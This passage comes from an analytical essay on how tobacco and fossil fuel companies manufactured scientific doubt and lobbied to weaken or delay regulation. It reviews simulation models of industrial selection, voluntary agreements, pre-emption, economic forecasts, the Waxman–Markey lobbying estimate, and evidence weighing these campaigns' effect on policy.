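Weatherall and colleagues tested this by changing how the scientists were connected. The scientists agreed quickly when they all shared results with one another, and more slowly when each had only two contacts. When B succeeded 70% of the time and studies had 20 trials, policymakers did better with the slower community because they had longer to learn from it. When B succeeded 55% of the time and studies had five trials, they did better with the faster one because the propagandist had less time to influence them.

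This model extends an earlier one by the philosopher Kevin Zollman and complicates his result. Zollman found that scientists who communicate less can be more reliable, because a run of bad luck in a few early studies does not spread through the whole field. When a propagandist is present, communicating less can protect the scientists but harm everyone else. The kind of research also matters when a company calls for more of it. Another large study would help policymakers, but another decade of small ones could leave them further from the truth.

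### Paying scientists who already agree

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how a company could also change what scientists believe by funding honest scientists whose methods already tend to give results it likes.

Their main example is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s many cardiologists thought these drugs would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown at Harvard warned that they could be dangerous, and his group judged them by whether patients lived or died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the irregular heartbeats decreased, which took days or weeks to measure instead of years. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and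 began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept publishing, and his measure became the standard.

In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had recommended the same methods before and after he received industry money, so he could honestly say the money had not changed his views.

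The cancelled contracts complicate the example, because other researchers could have noticed what happened to Winkle and softened their own work. Holman and Bruner therefore simulate 20 scientists whom money cannot influence. In the simulation, a drug works 45% of the time, and leaving patients alone works 50% of the time. Each scientist's method makes the drug look somewhat better or worse than it is. A company funds anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin, and the money lets that scientist run more trials. Scientists occasionally leave, and newcomers usually learn their methods from the most productive people in the field.

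The more funding the company provided, the less likely the community was to settle on the right answer. Funding had no such effect if all the scientists used the same method, because the company then had nobody to favour. A public agency that funded the most productive scientists made matters worse, because company money had made some of them productive. An agency that ignored company-funded work when it chose whom to support improved the outcome.

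Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that the company in this model knows in advance how each scientist's experiments will tend to turn out. In their own simulation, the company starts without this knowledge. It funds some of 100 scientists and gradually learns from their conclusions whom to fund again. It has to make half of its choices at random, because otherwise it commits too early to scientists whose results favored it only by chance. The company can still disrupt the consensus, and when the scientists' methods differ enough, it leads the scientists to the wrong conclusion.

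The objection was reasonable, but it is weak in the heart drug case. The companies could read in a journal that Morganroth counted heartbeats and Lown counted deaths, and could guess which method would suit them.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also added a funder that chose scientists at random, which made it harder for the company to move the consensus. They suggest public agencies could try lotteries among proposals that pass a quality check. But their random funder could support as many scientists as the company could, so the result does not show that a small lottery would be enough.

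There is some evidence of industrial selection in medicine. Reviews of clinical research find that company-sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than independent studies do, although they score at least as well on the usual quality checks. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would leaving unfavourable results unpublished or comparing a new drug with too low a dose of its rival.

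Weatherall and colleagues point to the tobacco industry committee's support for Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work was sound, and it helped cigarette makers by giving people another cause to blame. Industrial selection also helps explain the survey in which most researchers funded by the industry's council said that smoking caused serious disease. The companies did not need these researchers to think cigarettes were safe if their research was about something else.

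### When a company stops paying for doubt

None of these models explains how much doubt a company would choose to buy. Bramoullé and Orset (2015), in *Manufacturing Doubt*, treat it as a business decision. Their government limits pollution to whatever level citizens would think best, given how harmful they believe the pollution is. The industry can pay for reports that say it is harmless, and citizens mistake these for independent science. If scientists put the odds of harm at O, and the industry publishes m reports, citizens end up with odds of

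O/R^m

where R measures how reliable people take a single experiment to be. If experiments give the right answer with probability P, then R = P/(1 − P).

In the main numerical example P is 0.647, so each report divides the odds by about 1.8. The industry's best policy depends on how sure the scientists are:

- **Up to 30% sure of harm.** The industry publishes nothing, because regulation is not yet much of a threat.
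- **Between 30% and 97%.** It publishes just enough to keep citizens at 30%. By the formula, this takes about 1.4 reports when scientists are 50% sure, five when they are 90% sure and seven when they are 97% sure.
- **Above 97%.** It stops completely, and public opinion jumps to match the scientists'.

The industry therefore spends the most on doubt just before it stops spending. It stops abruptly because the first few reports have little effect on people who are almost certain. When scientists are 98% sure, a single report lowers citizens' belief only to about 96%. Shifting opinion enough to weaken the regulation would take a long series of reports, and above the 97% threshold the series would cost the industry more than it would gain. That threshold is specific to this example. It would be higher if reports were cheaper, and if they were expensive enough the industry would never publish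 any.

Because the government in this model cares about how safe citizens feel, it may fund too little research, or fund research that gives the industry a better chance to reassure people falsely. Having an independent agency fund the research instead never makes society worse off in the model, and usually helps. *Manufacturing doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2018), the published version, also identifies a condition under which an industry spreads more doubt when it faces a pollution tax than when it faces direct limits.

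Bramoullé and Orset think the abrupt stop in their model fits sudden changes of position by tobacco and fossil fuel interests, but the fit is loose. Companies left the Global Climate Coalition one after another over several years, and cigarette makers were still disputing the evidence three decades after the Surgeon General's report. Companies with different costs would stop at different times, which could explain the staggered departures. But the model omits lawsuits, and the fear of losing in court gave cigarette makers a reason to keep denying addiction even after few people believed them.

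### What the models leave out

In the model of selective sharing, policymakers never ask why the propagandist is sending them these studies. Suppose one learned that 20 scientists each run one ten-trial study per round and that the propagandist forwards every result unfavourable to B. If B were the worse option, about ten studies should arrive each round, but only about five do. A policymaker who took account of the 15 or so studies that were not forwarded would multiply the odds in favour of B by about 15 in an average round, from the propagandist's messages alone.

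The deception therefore depends on hiding the selection, which is why it matters that companies worked through front groups and consultants who did not disclose their funding. For the same reason, the models describe smokers and voters better than they describe a congressional committee that knows it is hearing from an oil lobbyist. Weatherall and colleagues accept that policymakers could learn to adjust for filtered evidence, but note that propagandists often are qualified scientists or pose as them. In other work, however, O'Connor and Weatherall found that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources split a community into permanently opposed camps.

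Companies may be able to create doubt even when a policymaker considers people's motives. *Merchants of Doubt: Corporate Political Influence when Expert Credibility is Uncertain* presents a signalling model in which a company can suggest that an environmental group is too extreme to believe, or set up a think tank to testify. In this model, the company does best if the think tank sometimes takes radical positions that are not credible, instead of always acting as a trustworthy moderate.

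Another assumption is that scientists never run out of misleading results. *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* (Schöppl, 2025) criticises this and models 30 scientists who exchange arguments about only nine pieces of evidence. When a quarter of them shared only misleading evidence, the group's average error roughly doubled for much of the simulation. The harm faded later because the others found and shared the remaining evidence. Real research lies between unlimited evidence and nine pieces. Scientists can always run another small study, but a question such as whether smoking causes lung cancer does get settled.

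The models show only that selective sharing can work. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that their results, combined with the historical record, give strong reasons to think that the tobacco industry's strategy was an important cause of delay. The simulations support that argument less than Weatherall and colleagues suggest, because they did not base the effect size or the study sizes on actual smoking research.

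The large cohort studies of smoking were poorly suited to selective sharing, because the gap in death rates between smokers and non-smokers was so wide that chance would almost never lead one of these studies to the wrong conclusion. The model better fits noisier evidence, such as the early mouse experiments, one of which produced no cancers, or the temperature record of a single city like Minneapolis. It also leaves out political donations and the many doctors and legislators who smoked. Either could have delayed regulation even if every policymaker had read every study.

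## How lobbying weakened and delayed laws

Tobacco and fossil fuel companies tried to influence laws as well as cast doubt on the evidence, because a legislator who accepts all the science can still vote for a weak law. They offered governments voluntary agreements instead of regulation, asked Congress to stop states from setting stricter rules, and paid economists to forecast what regulation would cost. A few companies later publicly supported regulation, as some AI developers do now.

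### Voluntary agreements

British governments relied on voluntary agreements with cigarette makers for about twenty years. Under the first, in 1972, packets carried "health hints" such as "leave a long stub", according to Gilmore and colleagues. Warnings became compulsory only in 1991, when they covered 6% of the packet. The requirement followed a European directive that Margaret Thatcher's government had opposed.

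The terms of an agreement could depend on which minister negotiated it. In the mid-1970s the tobacco industry wanted a lenient code on sports sponsorship. Its representative, Tony Garrett, lobbied the sports minister, Denis Howell, over informal lunches. *Bringing you the best*, a history of cricket sponsorship, recounts that David Owen, a health minister, wanted to freeze the companies' spending on sponsorship, while Howell and Garrett wanted it to rise with inflation. Owen moved to another post in September 1976 and his proposed tobacco legislation lapsed. Howell then drafted the agreement without close supervision from the health department.

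Gilmore and colleagues cite a 1989 strategic plan prepared for a major British tobacco company as evidence that cigarette makers knew these agreements were ineffective. One company's plan is weak evidence about a whole industry, but documents from Lebanon support the same conclusion. In 2000, when Lebanon's health ministry was discussing an advertising ban, people working for the industry planned to decide which marketing practices they could give up, preferably voluntarily. They hoped this would "put the matter to bed" for many years, according to *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon*.

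In 1970, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed requiring cigarette manufacturers to disclose each brand's tar and nicotine, as measured by a smoking machine. Philip Morris and other leading manufacturers offered to print the figures voluntarily. The offer led the commission to suspend the rule, which it never revived, according to the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good*.

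The rule would have required the same machine figures, so the deal itself did smokers little harm. But the figures were misleading, because a machine takes identical puffs while a person smoking a diluted cigarette takes bigger ones. In 1975 Philip Morris researchers reported that smokers got no less smoke from Marlboro Lights than from regular Marlboros. When the commission asked about such behaviour in 1983, the company withheld this study. In 1998 Philip Morris and three other companies told the commission that the evidence that smokers behaved this way was "highly equivocal".

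*Healthy people and healthy profits?* points out that voluntary codes cost the public little and can achieve better compliance than poorly enforced laws. But a regulator must be able to see when a code is failing, and in this case Philip Morris was withholding the evidence.

### The 1965 labelling act

In 1964, a few months after the Surgeon General's report, the FTC decided that cigarette advertising was misleading. It proposed a warning that smoking was dangerous to health and "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". The warning would appear on packets from January 1965 and in advertisements from July. The companies first won a postponement and then turned to Congress, according to the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*.

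Earle Clements, a former senator who lobbied for the tobacco industry, wanted Congress to handle the matter because an elected body would be easier to lobby than an appointed commission, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The industry also manufactured doubt at the hearings by presenting physicians who testified that there was no real evidence that smoking was harmful.

The act Congress passed in 1965 required packets to carry the words "Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It dropped any mention of cancer and death, and did not require tar and nicotine figures. Until mid-1969, it also barred the FTC, states and cities from requiring any other health warning on packets or any health warning in advertisements. This is pre-emption, in which a higher level of law blocks lower levels from acting.

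The official reason, according to the Congressional Research Service, was to protect commerce from "diverse, non-uniform, and confusing" labelling rules. A lawyer later told the US Supreme Court that manufacturers had warned Congress they could not do business nationally if states and the FTC all demanded different labels. The complaint was reasonable, but Congress could have answered it with a single strong label. The need for uniform labels does not explain the mild wording or the ban on warnings in advertisements.

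The FTC soon reported "virtually no evidence" that the label had any significant effect. Meanwhile, the companies were spending about $200 million a year on radio and television advertising. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) argues that the act blocked local efforts for decades to control cigarette advertising, and that the label gave the companies a defence against smokers who sued.

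Makers of chewing tobacco and snuff did the same twenty years later. In 1985 Massachusetts required snuff to carry a warning about addiction and mouth cancer, and by January 1986, 26 states had passed labelling laws. According to *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning*, these laws pushed the industry to negotiate a federal warning that would override the state ones. The industry therefore had a reason to want a national law, provided it could influence the wording.

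### Forecasts of economic ruin

Companies also told legislators that strong laws would do more harm than good. In *The Policy Dystopia Model*, Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore (2016) analysed 65 papers on how tobacco companies had opposed taxes and marketing restrictions. They named their model after the future the companies kept describing, in which a well-meant health policy fails and harms everyone. The companies predicted lost jobs, falling tax revenue, smuggling and expensive lawsuits. They talked about losses to shopkeepers, farmers and taxpayers and played down their own. They dismissed the health benefits as unproven and ignored the economic benefits of a healthier population.

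They also arranged for other people to make these arguments. A 1989 Philip Morris document said the company would speak sometimes under its own name, sometimes as independent scientists and businessmen, and sometimes "as the smoker".

Such predictions can be right, and high cigarette taxes do encourage smuggling. But in Canada, R.J. Reynolds helped make that prediction come true. One of its companies kept smuggling networks going while a front group it had created campaigned against smuggling. The industry then used the smuggling problem to get a tax rise reversed.

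Legal threats could delay laws even when the legal arguments behind them were doubtful. A British American Tobacco document recommended lobbying governments with trade-treaty arguments even where those arguments were "not conclusive in themselves". Companies used such arguments to delay large warnings on Canadian packets by 11 months. In New Zealand, the threat of litigation helped delay plain packaging by several years, according to *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*.

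Ulucanlar and colleagues drew on research on industry interference, much of it historical and from rich countries. Their analysis can show how companies argued, but not how often those arguments changed legislators' votes.

The oil industry got its forecasts from professional economists. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) traces the work of Charles River Associates, a consulting firm that the API, the oil trade association, first hired to make such forecasts in about 1991. That year David Montgomery, an economist at the firm, calculated that cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20% would take a tax of $200 a ton and shrink the American economy by 1.7% by 2020. In a 1992 letter to The New York Times, William O'Keefe of the API cited the firm, calling it an economics research organisation, but did not mention that the API had paid for the study.

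In 1997, before the Kyoto conference, Montgomery, Paul Bernstein and Thomas Rutherford estimated the cost of a climate treaty with a model of the world economy. They worked roughly as follows:

1. They projected that without a treaty, emissions in rich countries would grow by about 60% by 2030.
2. They calculated how much energy prices would have to rise for people to use little enough energy to bring emissions back to 1990 levels or lower.
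3. They converted the higher prices into lost output, jobs and trade.

The answer depended on how easily the economy could switch to clean energy, and the economists assumed that it would be very hard. In their model, carbon-free energy always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times in the optimistic case. They arrived at a carbon price of $200 to $350 a ton in 2010, rising to $430 to $580 in 2030.

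They put no value on the warming that the treaty would prevent. A study that leaves out this benefit can estimate what a treaty costs but not whether it is worth the cost. Bernstein later told Franta that the models were suited to comparing different ways of achieving the same cut in emissions, and that people should not have used them to argue for doing nothing. He thought the API knew that the models "would produce the results the API wanted". If he was right, this was industrial selection, as with the heart drugs, because the economists' standard methods already counted only costs.

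For almost two decades, members of Congress quoted the firm's figures to oppose climate measures. In 2009 Representative Virginia Foxx called the firm "independent". In 2013 Senator James Inhofe said that, to his knowledge, nobody had challenged it, although an environmental group had commissioned a critique in 2005.

Franta concludes that the firm's economists played a key role in defeating these measures. His evidence shows that opponents used the reports, but some of them, such as Inhofe, who represented the oil state of Oklahoma, would have voted no anyway. Franta discloses that he has been a consulting expert in climate lawsuits. Bernstein's best defence of the work is that academic modellers, including a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were doing something similar. That makes the firm look less unusual, though oil companies helped fund that group too.

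### What lobbying did to the Waxman–Markey bill

One study has tried to measure how much lobbying changed the Waxman–Markey climate bill's chances of becoming law. The bill would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit, aiming to cut emissions to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020 and 80% below by 2050. It narrowly passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and died in the Senate in 2010. Companies spent about $700 million lobbying for or against it.

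The economists Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, first had to work out which companies expected to gain and which expected to lose. They did not rely on what the companies said. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* and Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*, explain the method:

1. **The bill's chances.** In a prediction market, people were betting on whether the bill would become law. The price of a bet gave a running estimate of the probability.
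2. **The stakes for each company.** Meng and Rode compared this probability with the share prices of companies that lobbied on the bill. Suppose the bill's chance rises by ten percentage points and a company's shares fall by 1% as a result. Investors then seem to think that the bill would cost the company about 10% of its value.
3. **The spending.** They matched these estimates with lobbying records, and found that companies with more at stake had generally spent more.
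4. **The effect.** They put the results into a game-theoretic model, in which each company spends money to shift the odds its own way. From this they calculated the bill's chance if nobody had lobbied.

Lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, a drop of 13 percentage points, or almost a quarter of its original chance. Earlier research had estimated the worldwide damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion, in 2018 dollars. Multiplying that by 13% gives an expected cost of about $60 billion from lobbying.

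Companies that expected to gain from the Waxman–Markey bill spent more in total on lobbying than those that expected to lose, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, but the likely losers lobbied more effectively. Meng and Rode suggest that the losers may have been better organised or better informed, or may have lobbied on related issues, but lacked the data to tell. Senate rules probably also helped opponents, because supporters needed 60 votes to end debate, so 41 senators could block the bill.

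The $60 billion is an average over what might have happened. The actual cost of the lobbying was either zero, if the bill would have failed anyway, or the full $467 billion, if lobbying killed it. The $467 billion figure assumes that later Congresses would have kept the law and that it would have cut emissions as planned. It also depends on the Obama administration's estimate of the harm from each ton of carbon dioxide.

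The 13-point estimate also assumes that the people betting were well informed and that Meng and Rode separated the bill's effect on share prices from that of other news. They left out private companies and campaign groups, although listed companies accounted for about 86% of the spending. Contrary Magazine's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* adds that Meng and Rode could not be certain of the effect of other events, such as the BP oil spill and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which cost the Democrats their sixtieth vote.

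The study also measures all corporate lobbying, not the effect of doubt about climate science. It counts a company that objected only to fuel costs the same as one that told senators the planet was not warming. FedEx and Boeing spent the most among the likely losers, while Chevron was among the likely winners.

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, found a much smaller effect. She examined all federal energy legislation in the 2007–2009 Congress and estimated that energy companies' lobbying spending had a statistically significant but very small effect on whether a policy became law. The spending still earned an average return of over 130%, presumably because even a slight change in the odds is valuable when a law is worth a lot to a company. Both results could be right if lobbying matters more on the rare bill that attracts $700 million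 in lobbying, but it would be a mistake to apply the 13 points to other laws.

Meng and Rode suggest that future bills give more free permits to the companies most likely to oppose them. The permits would in effect pay these companies to drop their opposition, which may be unpopular, but a weaker bill that passes could still cut emissions more than a stronger one that fails.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

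In June 2009 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco, with the support of Philip Morris, the market leader. Glantz and colleagues describe the law as a compromise between the company and health organisations. The FDA could now restrict harmful ingredients and lower nicotine levels. Congress also required large graphic warnings and repealed the federal bar on state advertising rules. But it prohibited the FDA from banning cigarettes or reducing nicotine to zero, exempted menthol from a ban on flavourings, and stopped states from setting their own product standards.

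Glantz and colleagues, who thought the health groups had conceded too much, considered Philip Morris's support strategic. In 1996 the company had begun an 11-year plan, Project Sunrise, to restore its reputation. In a 1998 legal paper, it favoured "reasonable" regulation, under which adults would accept the inherent risks of smoking and the government would be responsible for keeping them informed. Glantz and colleagues infer that the company hoped to shift liability away from itself. They add that almost any regulation would suit the market leader, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo.

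Philip Morris privately changed its position on regulation before the tobacco industry changed its public position. In 1999, while tobacco companies were fighting the FDA in court, Philip Morris wrote in an internal presentation that it was "desirable to work with regulators" on open questions about less harmful products (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013, *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute*).

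Philip Morris's dealings with the Federal Trade Commission support the idea that the company wanted protection from lawsuits. In 1998 it said it saw no need for official guidance on words such as "light", but in 2002 it asked the commission to regulate them. When smokers sued over those words, the company argued that the commission's existing policies already blocked the lawsuits, and the commission disagreed.

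Philip Morris probably did want the law, mostly for commercial reasons. It backed a bill that had a good chance of passing and that its rivals R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed. A company that wanted only good publicity would have avoided giving a regulator power over the nicotine in its main product. The law could still be good for smokers, but the company's commercial motives are a good reason to look closely at the clauses it negotiated.

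### ExxonMobil and the carbon tax

In January 2009, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, endorsed a carbon tax as a better policy than cap-and-trade, the approach the Waxman–Markey bill took a few months later. In 2017 the company became a founding member of the Climate Leadership Council, which proposed a tax starting at $40 a ton, with the revenue returned to citizens. In exchange, the government would give up much of its regulation of carbon dioxide. The first version of the plan would also have shielded companies from climate lawsuits.

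In June 2021 Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's journalism unit, published a secretly filmed video call with Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington who thought he was speaking to a recruiter. McCoy said a carbon tax was not going to happen and supporting one gave the company "a talking point". He also said the company had fought some of the science and joined "shadow groups" to oppose early climate efforts. Darren Woods, ExxonMobil's chief executive, condemned the remarks, said they did not represent the company's position and repeated its support for a price on carbon. McCoy apologised, and the Climate Leadership Council suspended ExxonMobil that August.

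McCoy was one employee, and he may have wanted to sound shrewd to someone who could offer him a job. But he lobbied Congress for a living, so he was well placed to know how hard the company was pushing for the tax. ExxonMobil had commercial reasons to prefer a tax to other climate policies. It sells natural gas, which a carbon tax would make more competitive with coal, and a steady tax is easier to plan for than changing regulations. So its executives could have sincerely preferred the tax while expecting never to pay it.

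ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax is weaker evidence of good faith than Philip Morris's help in passing a law that it then had to obey. ExxonMobil risked little, because Congress never came close to passing the tax. On the same call, McCoy described lobbying senators to weaken the climate measures in President Biden's infrastructure plan, which did have a chance of becoming law.

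## How much delay the campaigns caused

Governments acted slowly on both smoking and climate change, and companies campaigned to keep them slow, but that doesn't prove the campaigns caused the delay. Proof would require knowing which laws would have passed, and when, if the companies had stayed silent about the science or admitted what they knew. Nobody can observe this, so the case has to rest on indirect evidence about what people believed, how their beliefs affected policy, and what else delayed action.

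### What smokers believed

In January 1954, the month of the Frank Statement, Gallup asked Americans whether smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and 41% said yes, according to Proctor. The share who believed that smoking caused cancer was still only 44% in 1958, but it rose to 78% by 1968. In 1999, 92% said yes to Gallup's original question.

Public opinion hardly moved in the 1950s even though the evidence improved greatly, which is what a successful campaign would produce. But opinion moved a long way in the 1960s, while the companies kept up their denials. Doctors were also slow to accept the evidence, although they had better sources than newspaper advertisements. Many of them had a personal reason to doubt it, because they smoked. In the 1960 poll that found most doctors unconvinced, 43% said they smoked regularly and another 5% said they smoked occasionally.

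A smoker could also agree that cigarettes were "one of the causes" and still badly underestimate the danger. In 1959, pollsters working for Philip Morris found that many smokers thought cigarettes were bad for them but worried mainly about throat irritation. In a 1970 study for R.J. Reynolds, 68% of smokers either agreed that smoking in moderation was safe or did not know. In 1977, the psychologist Martin Fishbein told the Federal Trade Commission that almost half of smokers had not fully accepted that smoking was dangerous. Even in 1995, 30 to 40% of smokers in a national survey did not acknowledge their higher risk of heart disease and cancer.

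Cigarette makers later argued in court that the dangers of smoking had always been common knowledge, and hired historians to testify to it. If they were right, their campaign fooled almost nobody and caused little delay. Their argument is partly right about the late 1960s, when most Americans accepted that smoking was linked to cancer, but it is wrong about 1954. The companies knew from their own polls that customers underestimated the risk. They were also telling the public something different. In 1990, R.J. Reynolds wrote to an elementary school principal that scientists did not know what caused the diseases reported to be associated with smoking.

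Smokers also had a reason to wait for the industry's research. In 1955 Clarence Little of the industry's research committee said on television that if researchers found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, the committee would announce it immediately. But in a 1989 survey of scientists funded by the committee's successor, only one in six said their research had anything to do with smoking and health.

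Cigarette sales give some idea of how smokers reacted to news about the health risks. According to Jha's *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (2020), Americans bought 6% fewer cigarettes in 1954 than in 1952, but by 1957 they were buying more than before the drop. Proctor thinks this recovery suggests that the campaign largely succeeded. Filters are another possible explanation, because the companies were marketing filter cigarettes as the answer to the health scare. That reassurance was false, but companies could offer it without disputing the science, and Rothmans sold filters while conceding the link with cancer. Sales fell again in 1964, by 2%, and passed their previous peak the following year. By then the government had publicly given its verdict, so doubt about the evidence is a weaker explanation for the second recovery than for the first.

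### Experiments with industry messages

Experiments can separate the campaign's effect from everything else that was happening, at least on a small scale, while polls cannot. In one experiment in 1973, market researchers hired by the Tobacco Institute questioned people before and after they watched its film *Smoking and Health: The Need to Know*. Proctor recounts that the share who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer fell from 74.9% to 57.1%. The institute had shown the film to hundreds of thousands of people, including high school students. But the researchers measured opinion just after a one-sided film, and many viewers may have changed their minds back within weeks.

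*Manufacturing doubt* (Maani, van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2022) reports five randomised trials with members of online survey panels. The trials covered smoking and lung cancer, alcohol and breast cancer, drinking in pregnancy, sugary drinks and obesity, and fossil fuels and climate change. In total, 3,284 people read a text from an industry-funded organisation and 3,297 read one from an independent source. None of them knew who had written the text they read.

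The industry texts all used the same tactic of pointing to other possible causes. The smoking text, from a 1992 British American Tobacco document, described cancer as a complex disease associated with diet, viruses, heredity and stress as well as smoking, and said that only further research would resolve the gaps in knowledge. The independent text, from Britain's National Health Service, called smoking the biggest single risk factor for lung cancer and said it was responsible for more than 70% of cases (Maani and colleagues list the texts).

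Participants then said whether the product increased the risk. Maani and colleagues compared those who were certain that it did with those who were unsure or certain that it did not. The odds of being unsure or wrong were 1.6 times as high for people who had read the industry text as for those who had read an independent text (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.99). For example, if 20% of the readers of an independent text were unsure or wrong, about 29% of the readers of the industry text would be. Most of the difference came from people who were unsure.

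The effect was larger among people who knew less about the subject:

| Knowledge of the subject, by their own rating | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None or slight | 2.24 | 1.61–3.12 |
| Moderate | 1.85 | 1.38–2.48 |
| Very or extremely good | 1.28 | 1.03–1.60 |

These trials are the best direct evidence that industry messages can create doubt, but they do not show how much doubt the messages create on their own. Every participant read something, so part of the gap may exist because the independent texts informed people, not because the industry texts confused them. The trials also measured opinion only immediately after a single reading. Real campaigns repeat their messages for years, which could make the effect larger, but readers also hear from the other side and sometimes know who is paying, which could make it smaller.

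Scully, Brennan and colleagues (2017), in *Competing with big business*, tested whether hearing the case for a health policy first helps people resist industry arguments against it. They played mock radio segments to 6,000 Australian adults about taxes on sugary drinks or alcohol, or bans on sports sponsorship by their makers. About two weeks later, 3,285 of them heard an industry spokesperson argue against the policy. People who had earlier heard the case for the policy together with either a warning about the industry's arguments or a mother's story about her daughter resisted the spokesperson better than people who had heard only that the problem was serious. Everyone in the second round heard the industry message, so the experiment cannot show how much it reduced support. But the results suggest that the damage from a doubt campaign depends partly on how well its opponents campaign.

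### From doubt to votes

The companies thought that doubt affected policy. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, wrote to its president that for nearly twenty years the industry had followed a strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He judged that this had worked in lawsuits and in politics but was failing with the public. Panzer wanted a new publicity campaign, so he had more reason to stress the failure than to invent the political success, although lobbyists do tend to credit their own side's work.

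The Center for Climate Change Communication's *America Misled* (2023) cites market research in which industry groups and political strategists found that confusing people about the scientific consensus on climate change lowered their support for climate policy. This explains why companies attacked the consensus, but it is weaker evidence that the attacks changed any law, because many voters who support a climate policy in a survey do not choose candidates based on it.

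Farrell's 2016 study of more than 40,000 texts from 1993 to 2013 found that organisations that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations produced more polarising material than those that had not. He used software that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. This is good evidence about what the funded groups wrote, but Farrell did not measure who read it, or whether American voters and politicians would have divided over climate change without it.

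The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula think politicians mattered more than the campaigns did. In *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), they analysed more than 8,000 American newspaper, broadcast and cable stories about climate change. Coverage became more partisan as the subject became more prominent, and party leaders, especially Democrats, featured in it more than organised sceptics did. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), they compared news coverage with opinion polls over time and found that Republican voters became more sceptical after Democratic leaders spoke about climate change, apparently because they were reacting against the other party. On this account, most Republicans were responding to which party demanded action, rather than weighing the evidence and finding it uncertain.

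This seriously challenges the idea that misinformation drove public opinion, but less so the idea that companies delayed policy. A content analysis can count the politicians and sceptics in the news, but it cannot show what lobbyists and think tanks told politicians in private. Companies could have influenced Republican leaders, who then influenced their voters. But the party's position was not fixed even after two decades of industry campaigning. John McCain, its presidential candidate in 2008, supported a cap on greenhouse gas emissions. The dispute is therefore about why Republican leaders hardened their position after that. Studies of news coverage cannot settle it, and neither can Meng and Rode's estimate for the Waxman–Markey bill, because it covers lobbying of every kind.

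### Obstacles that had nothing to do with doubt

Addiction is the strongest rival explanation for why smoking persisted. Correcting what people believed would not have been enough to end it. By 1968 most Americans accepted that smoking caused cancer, but national cigarette sales did not peak until the early 1980s. In 2000, a year after 92% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, 23.2% of adults still smoked, according to *State and Sociodemographic Trends in US Cigarette Smoking With Future Projections*.

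Yet the companies were partly responsible for addiction, because they denied it in public and for decades could have made cigarettes with very little nicotine. Doubt does the most damage before addiction sets in, when a teenager is deciding whether to start, and later when a smoker is deciding whether quitting is worth the trouble. On average, smokers who quit at 40 gain about nine years of life compared with those who carry on, and those who quit at 50 gain about six. False reassurance that keeps someone smoking through their forties therefore shortens their life by about three years on average.

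Politicians had their own reasons to delay. Tobacco brought in tax revenue and supported farmers in several states with powerful members of Congress. The statistician Theodore Holford told Yale Alumni Magazine that President Kennedy was reluctant to act on smoking and "punted" the question to the Surgeon General. Kennedy may have been reluctant because he expected a fight with tobacco-growing states, even if he didn't doubt the science.

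The rival explanations for the delay are stronger for climate change than for tobacco. Coal, oil and gas supplied most of the world's energy, and in the 1980s and 1990s solar and wind power were too expensive to replace them on a large scale. Even a legislator who fully accepted the Charney report would have had to ask voters to pay more for fuel to prevent harm that would mostly come decades later.

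Countries also have an incentive to free-ride, meaning to let others pay for a benefit that everyone shares. Suppose that avoiding a ton of emissions costs a country $30 and prevents $50 of damage worldwide, including $5 of damage in that country. The world as a whole gains $20, but the country loses $25, so a perfectly informed government that cared only about its own citizens would refuse. In July 1997 the US Senate, including many senators who accepted the science, voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

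Within a country, people also fight over who pays. The costs of climate policy fall on identifiable groups, such as coal miners, drivers and steelmakers, while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone, including people not yet born. The groups that lose can therefore organise more easily than the people who benefit, and they can oppose a policy without saying anything false. In 2018 French drivers protested so fiercely against rising fuel taxes that the government dropped a planned increase. They objected to the cost and to who had to bear it.

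Because these causes can depend on one another, their shares of the blame need not add up to 100 percent. Suppose a climate bill fails by a few votes because some senators fear the cost and can excuse themselves by saying that the science is unsettled. The bill might have passed if fossil fuels had been cheaper to replace, and it might also have passed if the senators had lacked that excuse. If both are true, each cause was necessary for the bill to fail. Evidence that cost mattered a great deal therefore does not show that doubt had little effect.

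### Countries with weaker industries

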